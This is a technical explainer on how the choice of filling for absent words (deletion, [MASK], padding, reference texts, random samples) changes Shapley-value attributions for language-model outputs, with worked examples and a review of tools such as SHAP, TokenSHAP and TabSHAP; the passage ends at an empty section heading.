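# Imputation choices in Shapley-value explanations of language models

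## What a Shapley value for text measures and why absent words need a filling

A Shapley-value explanation of a language model divides one number from the model's output among the parts of a single input text. If a model rated a review as positive, for example, the explanation gives each word an amount, which is positive if the word pushed the rating up and negative if it pushed the rating down. Computing these amounts requires running the model many times on versions of the text in which some words are absent. Language models have no input that means "absent", so whoever computes the explanation has to decide what the model will see instead: a closed-up gap, a symbol such as an underscore, a word from some other text, or a word that a second model proposes. This choice, called the imputation or filling, can change the amounts, including their signs.

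Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and return a probability for every token that could come next. Mindful Modeler's newsletter post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* uses the example "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which splits into eight tokens. The most likely next token is "No", at about 36 per cent. A language model can therefore be treated as a classifier with one class per token (about 200,000 for GPT-5), and methods for explaining classifiers apply to it. A researcher can choose one class, alter the input and record how the probability changes. Some models in this literature are built as classifiers, such as FinBERT, which takes a sentence about finance and returns probabilities for positive, neutral and negative sentiment.

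Such methods are called feature attribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines this narrowly as splitting a single prediction into contributions from the separate inputs, and distinguishes it from claims about cause and effect outside the model. The obvious method, removing one word and measuring how much the output drops, can assign too much total credit or too little. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) gives the example of a two-part input whose output is 1 when both parts are present and 0 otherwise. Removing either part lowers the output by 1, so the two credits add up to 2, although there was only 1 to divide. If instead either of two words is enough to produce the output, removing one changes nothing, and both get zero credit. The Shapley value is based on what a word adds to every possible subset of the other words, from none to all,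 and it gives each part one half in both cases.

### The formula and its guarantees

Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Each employee's share is a weighted average of how much profit rises when that person joins a group of colleagues, taken over all the groups there could be. For a text, the players are its words (or other parts), a coalition S is the set of players that stay in the input during one run, and the value function v(S) is the score that results, such as the probability of "positive". With N for the set of all n players, the Shapley value of player i is

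$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket holds the marginal contribution of i, which is the score with i added to the coalition minus the score without it. The sum runs over every coalition S that excludes i. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i when the players arrive in random order. There are |S|! ways to order the players before i, (n − |S| − 1)! ways to order those after, and n! orders in total. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in score when i arrives, with the players added one at a time in random order, which is how Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) describe it in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*.

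Player i is equally likely to arrive at any position, so the coalitions of each size carry the same total weight, 1/n. Roughly half the weight in a word's Shapley value therefore falls on texts in which at least half of the other words are missing. In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, Mohammadi (2024) asked a model to choose between flights A and B and divided the log-odds of "A" (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "A" to that of "B") among 49 pieces of the prompt. The 200-dollar price of flight A got a Shapley value of 0.19, but removing it from the otherwise complete prompt lowered the log-odds by 1.88, about ten times as much. A lone price among dozens of blanks has little effect on the model's answer, and the average counts such prompts as heavily as the nearly complete ones. What fills the blanks therefore probably matters a good deal to the resulting values.

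What people value in the formula is a set of guarantees:

- The Shapley values add up to f(x) − v(∅), where f(x) is the score of the full text and v(∅) the score with every player absent.
- A player that never changes v gets zero.
- Interchangeable players get equal values. Two players are interchangeable if adding either one to any coalition that contains neither gives the same score.
- The values for the sum of two games are the sums of the values (linearity).

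Shapley proved that no other rule has all four. The adding-up property follows from the shuffles. Within any one order, each intermediate score enters once as the "after" of one player and once as the "before" of the next, so all the scores cancel except the last and the first. *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) gives an example using FinBERT, whose sentiment score runs from −1 to 1. The score is 0.94 for a statement that a company reported strong earnings for the quarter, and −0.04 for a neutral comparison sentence. The Shapley values are 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter", which add up to 0.98, the difference between the two scores.

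Two small points in the literature can confuse readers. First, game theorists usually set v(∅) to zero because no players means no proceeds, but as Naudot and colleagues point out, an empty string is a valid input for which the model still returns a value. Some papers subtract this value from every v(S) and others leave it in, but the Shapley values are the same because the constant cancels inside the bracket. Second, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, the best-known family of these methods, derives uniqueness from a different list of properties and treats equal values for interchangeable players as a consequence of the others. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) gives a counterexample showing that this property must be assumed separately.

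### The filling is part of v

Every one of these guarantees concerns v, and a language model does not come with a v. It comes with a function f that takes a complete text. Lundberg and Lee already noted that most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing inputs, so that anyone who wants v(S) has to approximate it. The filling is what turns f into v. In general form,

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_S}\bigl[f(x_S,z)\bigr]$$

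where x_S stands for the words kept, z for whatever occupies the gaps, and q_S for the rule that produces z. Under deletion z is nothing at all and the gap closes. A marker is a fixed symbol in each gap, and a reference filling copies z from one chosen comparison text. With these there is a single z for each coalition and nothing to average. A random-sample filling draws z from data without regard to the words kept, a conditional filling draws it from what is likely given those words, and both average the scores over many draws. Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, treats the choice among such rules as a precondition for computing v at all.

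Only one of the 2ⁿ coalitions, the full text, has no gaps, so every other score in the formula depends on the filling. In van Batenburg's formal version of this point, the Shapley values depend on the model only through its outputs on inputs that the removal rule can produce.

The guarantees hold under every filling, so they cannot determine which one to use. Sundararajan and Najmi write that the various ways of defining v give such different results that the uniqueness theorem becomes "meaningless". That goes a little far, since the theorem still rules out every other way of dividing a given v. But it does not favour one v over another, so an analyst who cites it to defend a particular explanation has yet to justify the choice of v.

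The zero guarantee is the easiest to misread. It applies to a player that never changes v, but an input that the model ignores can still change v. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used three of ten patient measurements. With a filling conditional on the measurements kept, the seven unused ones still received non-zero values, because fixing any of them changes which patients the average runs over. Chen and colleagues warn against this confusion between properties of the game and properties of the model. Sarpong and Commey say the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution, and Mohammadi writes of the word-by-word analysis that a different replacement "defines a different question".

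In statistics, imputation has an older and more common meaning: estimating the missing entries in a dataset. For example, if a clinic failed to record some patients' blood pressure, an analyst might estimate the missing readings before training a model. Papers about SHAP use both meanings, so they are easy to confuse. *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) finds that the choice of method for estimating missing data can shift Shapley values, and that lower prediction error on test data does not necessarily mean more accurate Shapley values. In that setting, the missing entries had true values, and imputation changes the model because the model learns from the completed data. In a text explanation, the text is complete and the model is already trained. The analyst removes words on purpose, so the only true word to recover is the one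 just removed. A project can involve both kinds of imputation if a model is trained on data with estimated entries and its explanation also needs a filling.

### "Not bad" under two fillings

A two-word text can show how the choice of filling changes a conclusion. Suppose a sentiment model gives "not bad" a positive-sentiment score of 0.7 (all numbers here are invented). If absent words are deleted, the model scores "bad" alone at 0.1, "not" alone at 0.4, and the empty text at 0.5.

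Now suppose a second model fills each gap with words that fit. When "bad" stays, the model produces "not bad" (0.7), "very bad" (0.05) and "so bad" (0.15), which average 0.3. When "not" stays, it produces "not good" (0.15), "not bad" (0.7) and "not great" (0.05), which also average 0.3. Assume the empty case remains at 0.5.

| Words kept | Score under deletion | Score under infill |
|---|---|---|
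| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| "bad" | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| "not bad" | 0.7 | 0.7 |

With two players there are two orders, each with weight one half. Under deletion:

- "not": ½[(0.4 − 0.5) + (0.7 − 0.1)] = +0.25
- "bad": ½[(0.1 − 0.5) + (0.7 − 0.4)] = −0.05

Under the infill:

- "not": ½[(0.3 − 0.5) + (0.7 − 0.3)] = +0.10
- "bad": ½[(0.3 − 0.5) + (0.7 − 0.3)] = +0.10

Both pairs of values add up to 0.20, which is 0.7 − 0.5, as they must. But we would conclude from deletion that "bad" lowered the rating, and from the infill that it raised the rating exactly as much as "not" did. The arithmetic is correct in both cases. The equal-values guarantee also holds in both, because it requires the two words to get the same value only if they are interchangeable, which they are under the infill but not under deletion.

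The Shapley value of "bad" can be rearranged as ½[f(x) − v(∅)] + ½[v("bad") − v("not")]. The first term is 0.10 under either filling. The second is −0.15 under deletion and zero under the infill, so the disagreement comes only from how the model scores each word when the other is absent. Deletion leaves "bad" by itself, and the model scores it 0.1. The infill puts a word back in front of "bad", and one time in three that word is "not", which is supposed to be absent. This raises v("bad") to 0.3.

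Under deletion, "bad" lowers the score by 0.4 when it arrives first and raises it by 0.3 when it arrives after "not". Its Shapley value of −0.05 is the average of these two large effects, and a modest change in either could make it positive. The average alone doesn't distinguish "bad" from a word that has almost no effect whatever other words are present. Mohammadi therefore reports three numbers for each player: the Shapley value, the effect of adding the player alone, and the effect of leaving it out of the complete prompt. The last two require no extra runs. In the flight prompt, the 350-dollar price had a Shapley value of −0.03 and a left-out effect of +1.50.

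### Players, fixed text and the score

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) distinguishes three choices behind any explanation of this kind: how to remove parts of the input, which model behaviour to examine, and how to summarize the results. Here, the filling is the removal rule, the score is the behaviour, and the Shapley value is the summary. Before making these choices, the analyst has to decide what counts as a part. The score and the choice of parts belong to the definition of v as much as the filling does, so an analyst who compares two fillings has to keep both fixed.

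*Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a software library from Meta that lets the user choose tokens, words, phrases, whole sentences or named fields as players. Single tokens are the simplest choice but often a poor one. A tokenizer may cut "spending" into "sp" and "ending", and replacing "Palm" in "Palm Coast" while keeping "Coast" is likely to give the name of a town that does not exist. The paper's example is a template that describes a person and leaves the model to supply their "personal interests". The players are the person's name, city, state, occupation and pronoun. The words between them are the same in every run, so they get no credit and are present even in the empty coalition. In this example, v(∅) is therefore the score of a complete sentence about somebody else.

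Merging small players into larger ones can greatly change how credit is divided. Mohammadi measured the share of total credit, ignoring signs, that went to prices and travel times for one model (Qwen 3.8 27B) on sixteen flight questions. The median share was 19.1 per cent with 49 players, 40.8 per cent when each price or time shared a player with the words around it, and 64.7 per cent when all the other words were merged into one player. A price or time merged with nearby words also receives their credit, and contributions of opposite sign cancel within a merged player.

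The score is usually a probability, its logarithm, or log-odds. *TextGenSHAP* (2023) defines one value function on the probability of a given output and another on its logarithm. For a target text of several tokens, Miglani and colleagues add up the log-probabilities of the tokens. Contributions also depend on the target. In their example, "Palm Coast" gets +1.08 towards "golfing", −0.88 towards "hiking" and −0.27 towards "cooking". Mohammadi prefers log-odds because contributions add on that scale, while the probability scale compresses changes near 0 and 1. A rise from 0.98 to 0.99 is a tenth the size of a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 in probability, but it is larger in log-odds (0.70 against 0.41).

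If we recompute the "not bad" example in log-odds, deletion gives "bad" −0.47 and "not" +1.32. Infilling gives each word +0.42 when we average the log-odds of the filled texts and leave the empty case at even odds. The sign for "bad" still flips between the two methods, but its deletion value no longer looks negligible beside that of "not". Dismissing the flip as noise around zero therefore depends on using the probability scale.

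Some models do not return the log-probabilities that these scores need. GPT-5 and Claude return none, according to Mindful Modeler, and other closed models return them only for the top few tokens. An analyst can instead estimate a probability by asking the same question repeatedly, or score the generated text itself. Naudot and colleagues score each coalition's answer by how similar its text is to the answer to the full prompt.

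### Random orders and what they cost

An exact calculation needs v for every coalition. This is feasible for ten or eleven players (2¹¹ is 2,048) but not for 49, which form about 560 trillion coalitions. The standard remedy follows the shuffling description. It starts with every player absent, adds the players one by one in a random order, runs the model after each addition, and credits each change to the player just added. It then repeats this with new orders and averages the results. One order takes about n model calls. Each call provides the "after" value for one player and the "before" value for the next, which halves the number of runs compared with estimating every player separately, as Chen and colleagues explain. This also keeps the adding-up property exact however few orders one draws. Chen and colleagues report that the averages settle faster if one also evaluates the complement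 of each sampled coalition.

Mohammadi used 1,000 orders for 49 players, which takes about 50,000 prompts to explain a single answer. Others use far fewer. Mindful Modeler puts the minimum at a couple of hundred calls, and *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), a study of language models that classify financial records, reports a fivefold cut in calls from changing a setting of the permutation estimator. Fewer calls mean more sampling error, so two explanations computed from a handful of orders can differ for that reason alone, even when both use the same filling.

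A filling that involves sampling requires more model calls. Ten draws for each coalition would turn 50,000 calls into 500,000, and a conditional filling also requires running the model that writes the replacements. Because Shapley values are linear, those for a random-sample filling are the average of the values from each comparison text alone. An analyst can therefore avoid repeated draws for each coalition by drawing one comparison text per order and keeping it for the whole order, and the estimate will still be right on average. The individual contributions then vary more, so the estimate needs more orders to converge.

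Sampling the model's output causes a subtler problem, because the model can write a different answer each time it sees the same coalition. The score after adding one word may then differ from the score before adding the next, so the two no longer cancel and the Shapley values need not sum to any particular total. Naudot and colleagues make the values add up again by storing the first result for each coalition and reusing it. Each stored result is still a single random draw, though, and only repeated draws will show how much of a word's value is due to chance. The problem doesn't arise when absent words are deleted or replaced with a marker and the score is read directly from the model's probabilities, because one call per coalition then gives v(S) exactly.

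## Deleting words or replacing them with a marker

The simplest fillings treat every absent word the same way, regardless of the rest of the text, and need no second text or second model. Six are common. They differ in what they leave in the word's place, and a model can react to that as well as to the loss of the word. The table shows what a model receives for the sentence "The plot was not very original" when a coalition keeps only "plot", "not" and "original".

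| Filling | What the model receives | Word positions | What "absent" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "plot not original" | Later words move left | The writer never used the word |
| [MASK] | "[MASK] plot [MASK] not [MASK] original" | Unchanged | Some word stands here, identity unknown |
| Padding or unknown-word token | The three words and three copies of a special token | Unchanged | Whatever the token meant in training, if anything |
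| Underscore or space | "_ plot _ not _ original" | Roughly unchanged | The writer left a blank |
| Zero embedding | Three word vectors and three vectors of zeros | Unchanged | A position with no content |
| Attention blocking | Six positions, three of which the others cannot read | Unchanged | Nothing can come from this position |

### What each filling does to the text

Deletion removes the absent words and joins the rest. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) builds its prompts this way. In the example, "original" moves from sixth place to third and the remaining words read like a headline, which a language model can probably still follow. Fluent results cause more trouble. Removing "not" alone leaves "The plot was very original", a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. The change in score then measures the difference between a claim and its denial, rather than the effect of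 having no information about whether the plot was original. Deleting single tokens can also produce unintended words, as when "spending" loses "sp" and becomes "ending".

Replacing words with a marker keeps every remaining word in its place, so the input still shows how many words are missing. This matters most for the empty coalition. Its value v(∅) is the score of a row of markers if words are replaced, but the score of an empty string, or of whatever fixed text surrounds the players, if they are deleted. Switching between the two methods therefore changes the total to be divided among the words.

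Underscores and spaces are ordinary text, so they work with closed models that accept only text. Models learn their meaning from training text, where underscores appear in forms, school exercises and computer code. A chat model may therefore treat a row of underscores as a request to fill in the blanks. Replacing words this way can also shift the positions of later tokens, because many tokenizers have a single token for a run of underscores or spaces, so six blanks in a row may become one or two tokens.

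Software that processes several texts at once adds padding tokens to the shorter ones and sets the model to ignore them. An analyst who puts padding in the middle of a sentence must decide whether the model should ignore it there too. Ignoring it amounts to attention blocking; otherwise, the model processes a token it may have learned nothing about in training. The unknown-word token once stood for words outside a model's vocabulary, but current tokenizers seldom need it because they break unfamiliar words into smaller pieces.

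The last two fillings act inside the model, so they require access to its weights. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a zero embedding replaces that list with zeros. This sounds like the purest form of absence, but the arithmetic of attention says otherwise. In a transformer (the type of network behind all the models discussed here), each position gathers information from the others as a weighted average. The weight on position j is

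$$a_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

where s is a relevance number that the model computes for each position it can read. In the first layer of a model without bias terms, a zero embedding gives s = 0, and e⁰ is 1, so the position still takes a share of the weight. Suppose two kept words have s = 2 and s = 1. Alone, they get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. With ten zeroed positions beside them they get 0.37 and 0.14, and about half of the total goes to positions that hold nothing. The more words are absent, the fainter the remaining ones become. In BERT, which adds a separate position vector to each word, the zeroed position does not even stay at zero.

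Attention blocking removes the word at position j from the attention sum, so its weight is zero and the other weights grow so that they still sum to one. If every layer blocks the word, the outputs at the remaining positions are the same as if the word had been deleted, except that those positions keep their original numbers. Blocking has to cover every layer because otherwise other positions can copy information from the word in an unblocked layer and carry it into later ones. The analyst must also avoid reading the score from a blocked position, which is an easy mistake in a left-to-right model because the prediction comes from the last token.

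### Trained and untrained mask states

Whether a marker works as "no information" depends on what the model learned to do with it. BERT and its relatives learned to guess hidden words from the text on both sides. [MASK] replaced many of those words, so the models learned to treat it as a missing word to infer. But BERT's training hid only about 15 per cent of the tokens in each text, far fewer than are missing from most of the texts used in a Shapley calculation. A sentiment classifier built on BERT is also trained again, usually on complete reviews in which [MASK] never appears.

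*EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) closes much of this gap by computing Shapley values on a BERT model fine-tuned on masked examples. The model is part of a defence against tampered text that classifies many versions of an input, each with 80 per cent of its words hidden at random, and takes a majority vote. When the Shapley calculation fills in missing words with [MASK], the heavily masked inputs therefore resemble the model's training examples.

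Ordinary left-to-right models, such as the GPT and Llama families, learn to predict each token from the tokens before it. This training never hides an earlier word, so the models have no token that marks a missing word, and researchers use another token instead. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, masked words for 50 open models and listed the token they used for each. They used the unknown-word token where they could and otherwise the padding token. The result was the unknown-word token for Llama 2 and Mistral, a reserved token for Llama 3, the end-of-text token for most of the Qwen models, the end-of-turn token for one Llama variant, and an image-padding token for four Qwen3 models.

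Several of these tokens probably introduce artefacts from outside the training distribution, although Qin and colleagues write that such a replacement cancels the word's meaning without doing so. Llama 2's tokenizer encodes unfamiliar characters as bytes, so its unknown-word token hardly ever occurs in training text. The end-of-text token does occur, but it usually separates unrelated texts, so the model may process a question with four such tokens in the middle as fragments of five documents.

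The marker token can also vary within a comparison meant to isolate another factor. Qin and colleagues compare Qwen3 models of six sizes and conclude that larger models are less sensitive to the wording of a prompt. They masked words with the image-padding token in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models and with the end-of-text token in the other four. Their measure compares each model with itself under two prompt templates, which reduces the problem, but a difference between the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models could still come partly from the marker. The study computes interactions between words instead of Shapley values, but both are calculated from scores of the same masked texts, so the problem also applies to Shapley values.

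Masked diffusion language models, a newer type, do have a trained mask state. They learn by restoring texts in which [MASK] has replaced a random share of the tokens, from none to all. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue for such models because of this property. They define the importance of an input token as the change in the model's output when a stand-in for absence replaces it, and they argue that this measure is meaningful only if training included inputs with that stand-in. Otherwise the output reflects how the model extrapolates to unfamiliar inputs. They list SHAP among the methods that fail this condition in standard practice, because zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks all lie outside the model's training distribution. They propose including masked states in the training objective, as they do for Steerling-8B,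 an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model.

The fit with Shapley values is closer than their argument requires. In masked diffusion each token goes behind the mask with probability t. If training draws t evenly between 0 and 1, then among the n − 1 players other than i the chance of keeping exactly s is

$$\int_0^1\binom{n-1}{s}(1-t)^{s}\,t^{\,n-1-s}\,dt=\frac{1}{n}$$

for every s from 0 to n − 1. The Shapley formula gives coalitions of each size this same total weight. A model trained in this way has practised on masked texts in the proportions that the formula uses, at least if the training masks fell on the same parts of the input as the players.

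Steerling-8B's input attributions use Integrated Gradients, not Shapley values. In its usual form, that method moves the input in small steps from a baseline to the real text and adds up the model's sensitivity along the way. The intermediate inputs blend mask and word embeddings. These blends correspond to no text, and masked training does not cover them. A Shapley calculation with [MASK] evaluates the model only on real masked texts. The argument for a trained baseline therefore supports Shapley values at least as well as it supports Integrated Gradients, but the paper's attributions provide no evidence of how Shapley values behave on such a model.

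Familiarity with a mask also does not make it neutral. A model trained to predict well from masked text learns, in the ideal case,

$$p(y\mid x_S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[p(y\mid x_S,z)\mid x_S\bigr]$$

which is its average prediction over the words z that could plausibly stand behind the masks. This is a conditional filling carried out inside the model. If "[MASK] bad" makes the model suspect "not bad", the absent "not" comes partly back, as it did under the infill in the earlier two-word example. Anyone who chooses [MASK] on a well-trained model to avoid guesses about the missing words gets the guesses anyway, without being able to inspect them.

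### What current tools do

Users who accept a tool's defaults are choosing a filling, often without noticing. In SHAP, the most widely used library, the default filling depends on the model's tokenizer, so two explanations made with the defaults may use different fillings. The text masker's default settings are `mask_token=None` and `collapse_mask_token='auto'`. `None` selects the tokenizer's own mask token if it has one and an ellipsis ("...") if it does not. `'auto'` keeps one mask token per absent token, but if the filling is an ellipsis, it merges each run of absent tokens into a single one. A BERT classifier therefore receives one [MASK] for each missing token, with positions intact, while a GPT-style model receives a shortened text with ellipses in it.

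SHAP's documentation example *Custom text generation and debugging biased outputs* shows how much the blank text can matter. It gives GPT-2 the sentence "I know many people who are Russian." and explains how likely the model is to continue with "They love their vodka!", then does the same for seven other nationalities. With every input token masked, the score for "vodka" is −9.30 on a logarithmic scale for all eight. "Russian" gets +2.65, which fits the stereotype, but the other seven complete sentences all score below the masked one. For "American", the score falls by 2.03, of which the word itself accounts for only 0.52. The seven tokens that all the prompts share account for the other 1.51, including 0.51 for "are". In the "Russian" sentence, the same seven tokens sum to only −0.26. The model is probably responding to the difference between a readable English sentence and a masked one,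 which the formula has to divide among the tokens. This is more plausible than "are" counting against vodka almost as strongly as "American" does.

*Explaining Sentiment Analysis*, an example in the documentation of shapiq (a library for Shapley values and interactions), is a similar case with [MASK]. It applies a DistilBERT classifier (a smaller relative of BERT), fine-tuned on film reviews, to "I really loved this amazing film" and "This movie was terrible and boring". Both have six tokens, so the empty coalition is the same row of six masks, whose score the example sets to zero. The favourable sentence then scores 0.472 and the unfavourable one −1.521. The classifier therefore scores the row of masks much closer to the favourable sentence than to the unfavourable one, and the Shapley values for the unfavourable sentence have a sum over three times as large in magnitude. Setting the masks'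 score to zero hides this imbalance from the reader. The example selects [MASK] explicitly and comes from a collection of games that the library marks as deprecated, so it does not show that [MASK] is shapiq's general default.

TokenSHAP and llmSHAP both delete absent players from the prompt. In TokenSHAP, the players are tokens or longer pieces of the prompt. In Naudot and colleagues' experiments with llmSHAP, they are symptoms in a list. The prompt reads "A patient is showing the following symptom(s)", followed by the symptoms and a request for a diagnosis. Deleting a symptom leaves the prompt grammatical but can change its meaning, because a doctor's list without fever is more likely to suggest that the patient has no fever than that nobody took their temperature.

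*TextGenSHAP*, a method for long documents, defines its value function on an input in which the padding token replaces every absent token and the kept tokens stay where they are. The method also restricts which parts of a document can attend to one another. This resembles attention blocking, but it is done for speed, and the absent tokens still become padding.

The marker can change with the task within one paper. Wang and Jia compare EnsembleSHAP with Shapley values computed by replacing words with [MASK] when a BERT classifier labels film reviews and news stories, and with a space when Vicuna-7B, a chat model, is given prompts designed to bypass its safety training. Each choice is sensible for its model, since Vicuna has no trained mask token. But if Shapley values identify the decisive words better in one task than in the other, comparing the tasks cannot separate the effects of the task,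 the model and the marker.

### Removing half a field

Tokens are poor players for the many prompts that contain records written out as text, such as a patient's measurements or a loan applicant's details. "Age: 50" may span four tokens, and if a coalition loses the "5", the text becomes "Age: 0". The model then scores an applicant aged zero who has a job and a mortgage, and the credit for "5" reflects its output on that impossible record. Replacing the "5" with a marker doesn't solve the problem, because "Age: _0" still reveals that the age is a multiple of ten when the field should be absent. Losing the field's name is no better, because "50" alone could be an age, a weight or a number of working hours.

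*TabSHAP* (Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi, 2026) avoids this by treating each whole field as a player. It writes each record as a string of pairs such as "age:50 workclass:private". When a field is absent, it omits the entire pair and does not substitute a placeholder, average or most common value, so no coalition can contain an age that was not in the record. The instructions around the record stay fixed.

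Deleting fields leaves a record with fewer fields than usual. Chaudhary and colleagues call the result a valid prompt, and its syntax is valid. But they fine-tuned their model on rows from tables with 14 fields (predicting income) and 13 fields (predicting heart disease), so a row with three fields is probably as new to the model as an unfamiliar marker would be. Keeping the name and writing "age:unknown" instead is a reference filling, which tests how the model responds when the age is reported as missing.

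TabSHAP's scores are also not exact Shapley values, and the way it estimates them affects how often the filling produces strange inputs. Its estimator, borrowed from TokenSHAP, takes up to 800 coalitions and gives each field the average score of the coalitions that contain it minus the average of those that do not. The sample includes every coalition that lacks just one field, and the rest are drawn evenly from all possible subsets, most of which are of middling size. With 14 fields, about 82 per cent of these subsets keep between five and nine. Adding fields in random orders, as a standard Shapley calculation does, would put only a third of the prompts in that range and include nearly empty records far more often. TabSHAP's estimator therefore mostly avoids the strangest inputs, but its scores lose the Shapley guarantees. TabSHAP then shifts the scores so that the lowest becomes zero and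 rescales them to sum to one, so a field with a score of zero ranks lowest but may still have an effect.

### When a fixed filling is defensible and how it fails

Deletion is easiest to defend when the text left after removing a player is something a person could have written, such as a list with one item fewer, a set of documents without one of them, or an email without its last paragraph. It also suits words that do not belong in the text. Horovicz and Goldshmidt test TokenSHAP by inserting random words into ordinary prompts, and the gap in average importance between original and inserted words is 0.033, against 0.017 for scores assigned at random. Deleting an inserted word moves the prompt back towards its natural form, so this test suits deletion particularly well and provides less evidence about deleting a "not" or a preposition.

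Keeping most of the text present also helps. Naudot and colleagues describe a sliding window that leaves out only a few neighbouring features at a time. With a window of three, no prompt lacks more than three symptoms. However, the resulting values do not always add up to the total. In their four-feature counterexample, the values sum to 1.25 instead of 2.

[MASK] is a reasonable choice for a model that learned to use it, if both its training and the classifier's fine-tuning included heavily masked texts. For a left-to-right model, it is an odd string with no special meaning. Padding is suitable only if the model is set to ignore it, which amounts to attention blocking, or was fine-tuned with padding in place of missing words. Underscores and spaces make sense for closed models and for prompts that resemble forms, where a blank has an ordinary meaning. Attention blocking is useful for deleting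 words without shifting the positions of the others, although blocked positions usually occur at the ends of texts and seldom in the middle of a sentence. Zero embeddings are the hardest to justify because, unless the model was trained with them, they are unfamiliar and dilute the influence of the remaining words.

An analyst can spot several signs of failure without computing anything new. The empty coalition should have a score that the analyst would accept for a text with no information. If the model classifies a row of masks as a favourable film review, every explanation of that model starts from a favourable score. Large values for words like "are", as in the vodka example, suggest that the formula is dividing the effect of broken text among whichever words are present. Reading twenty intermediate prompts, chosen at random from different coalition sizes, will usually show whether the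 filling has created false ages, reversed claims or accidental words.

When the model generates answers, the analyst should also read them. A chat model given fragments may respond with a request for clarification. TokenSHAP's score measures how closely a reply's wording matches the reply to the full prompt, so such a request scores low whatever the missing word meant. A preposition that the question needs to make sense can then look as important as the question's subject.

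The same failure is easier to miss with class probabilities. For each class, TabSHAP adds up the probabilities of the matching tokens among the ten most likely next tokens, then rescales these sums so that they total one. Suppose a damaged prompt leaves 1.2 per cent on "yes" and 0.8 per cent on "no", with the other 98 per cent on words that don't answer the question. Rescaling turns this into a 60 to 40 preference for "yes", and a reader can't tell from the explanation that the preference isn't real. Recording the total before rescaling for every coalition exposes the problem. If that total falls steadily as more words are removed, the model has stopped answering the question, and the Shapley values average over prompts to which it gave no real answer.

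## Replacing words with a reference text or random samples

An analyst can avoid blanks and fragments by putting ordinary words in every gap. The simplest source of such words is one chosen comparison text r, the reference:

$$v_r(S)=f(x_S,\,r_{\bar S})$$

Again, x_S denotes the words kept, and r_S̄ denotes the reference's words at all the other positions. If the input is again "The plot was not very original" and the reference is "The music was often rather loud", the coalition of "plot", "not" and "original" becomes "The plot was not rather original". When every player is absent, the model's input is the reference itself, so the Shapley values add up to f(x) − f(r).

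"The" and "was" stand in the same places in both texts, so adding either one to a coalition changes neither the text nor the score, and both words get exactly zero. If only k players differ from the reference, exact values therefore take only 2ᵏ model calls, however long the text is. But a zero may mean only that the text and the reference agree at that position. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, found this bias in an image classifier. With an all-black picture as the reference, dark pixels got little credit even where they mattered to the image. With 1,000 random training images as references, dark pixels got a large share of the credit.

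### Averaging over many references

Random-sample filling averages v_r(S) over references drawn from a dataset D:

$$v_D(S)=\mathbb{E}_{r\sim D}\bigl[f(x_S,\,r_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Sundararajan and Najmi call the two versions Baseline Shapley and Random Baseline Shapley. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, prove the rule that lets an analyst keep one comparison text per order: the second is the average of the first over the references. With w_S for the weight of coalition S in the Shapley formula,

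$$\phi_i(v_D)=\sum_S w_S\,\mathbb{E}_r\bigl[v_r(S\cup\{i\})-v_r(S)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}_r\bigl[\phi_i(v_r)\bigr]$$

because a weighted sum of averages is the average of the weighted sums.

Their hiring example shows what goes into such an average. A model recommends an applicant only if he is male and good at lifting, and this applicant is both. In the data, 10 per cent of people are neither, 40 per cent are men who lift badly, and 50 per cent are men who lift well. When the applicant is compared with someone who is neither, each attribute gets a credit of 0.5. When he is compared with a man who lifts badly, lifting gets 1 and being male gets 0. When he is compared with a man who lifts well, both get 0. The averages are 0.05 for being male and 0.45 for lifting, although the model treats the two attributes identically. Being male gets less credit because nine-tenths of the references are also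 men. The model rejects every woman, so it would be wrong to conclude from the 0.05 that it hardly uses sex. Similarly, a word gets less credit if it is common at its position in the sampled texts.

An average can also hide large values. Merrick and Taly explain a prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in a certain hour. The hour of day has an average Shapley value of only 3, although it has the largest value of any input against more than 60 per cent of the references, because its positive and negative values cancel. In a model of incomes, capital gains get −0.03 against the whole dataset but −0.70 against one cluster, which contains 4.4 per cent of the references and in which large gains push the predicted score close to 1. Merrick and Taly recommend looking at the spread of values before trusting the mean, and grouping references that produce similar values.

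Computing the values separately for each reference also gives a margin of error. With N references, the 95 per cent interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation divided by √N. In the bicycle example, with 100 references, the estimate of the hour's value was −10, with an interval from −36 to 15. Using the full test set narrowed the interval to between 0 and 5.1. SHAP's general-purpose estimator issued a warning when given more than 100 references.

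### What the comparison changes

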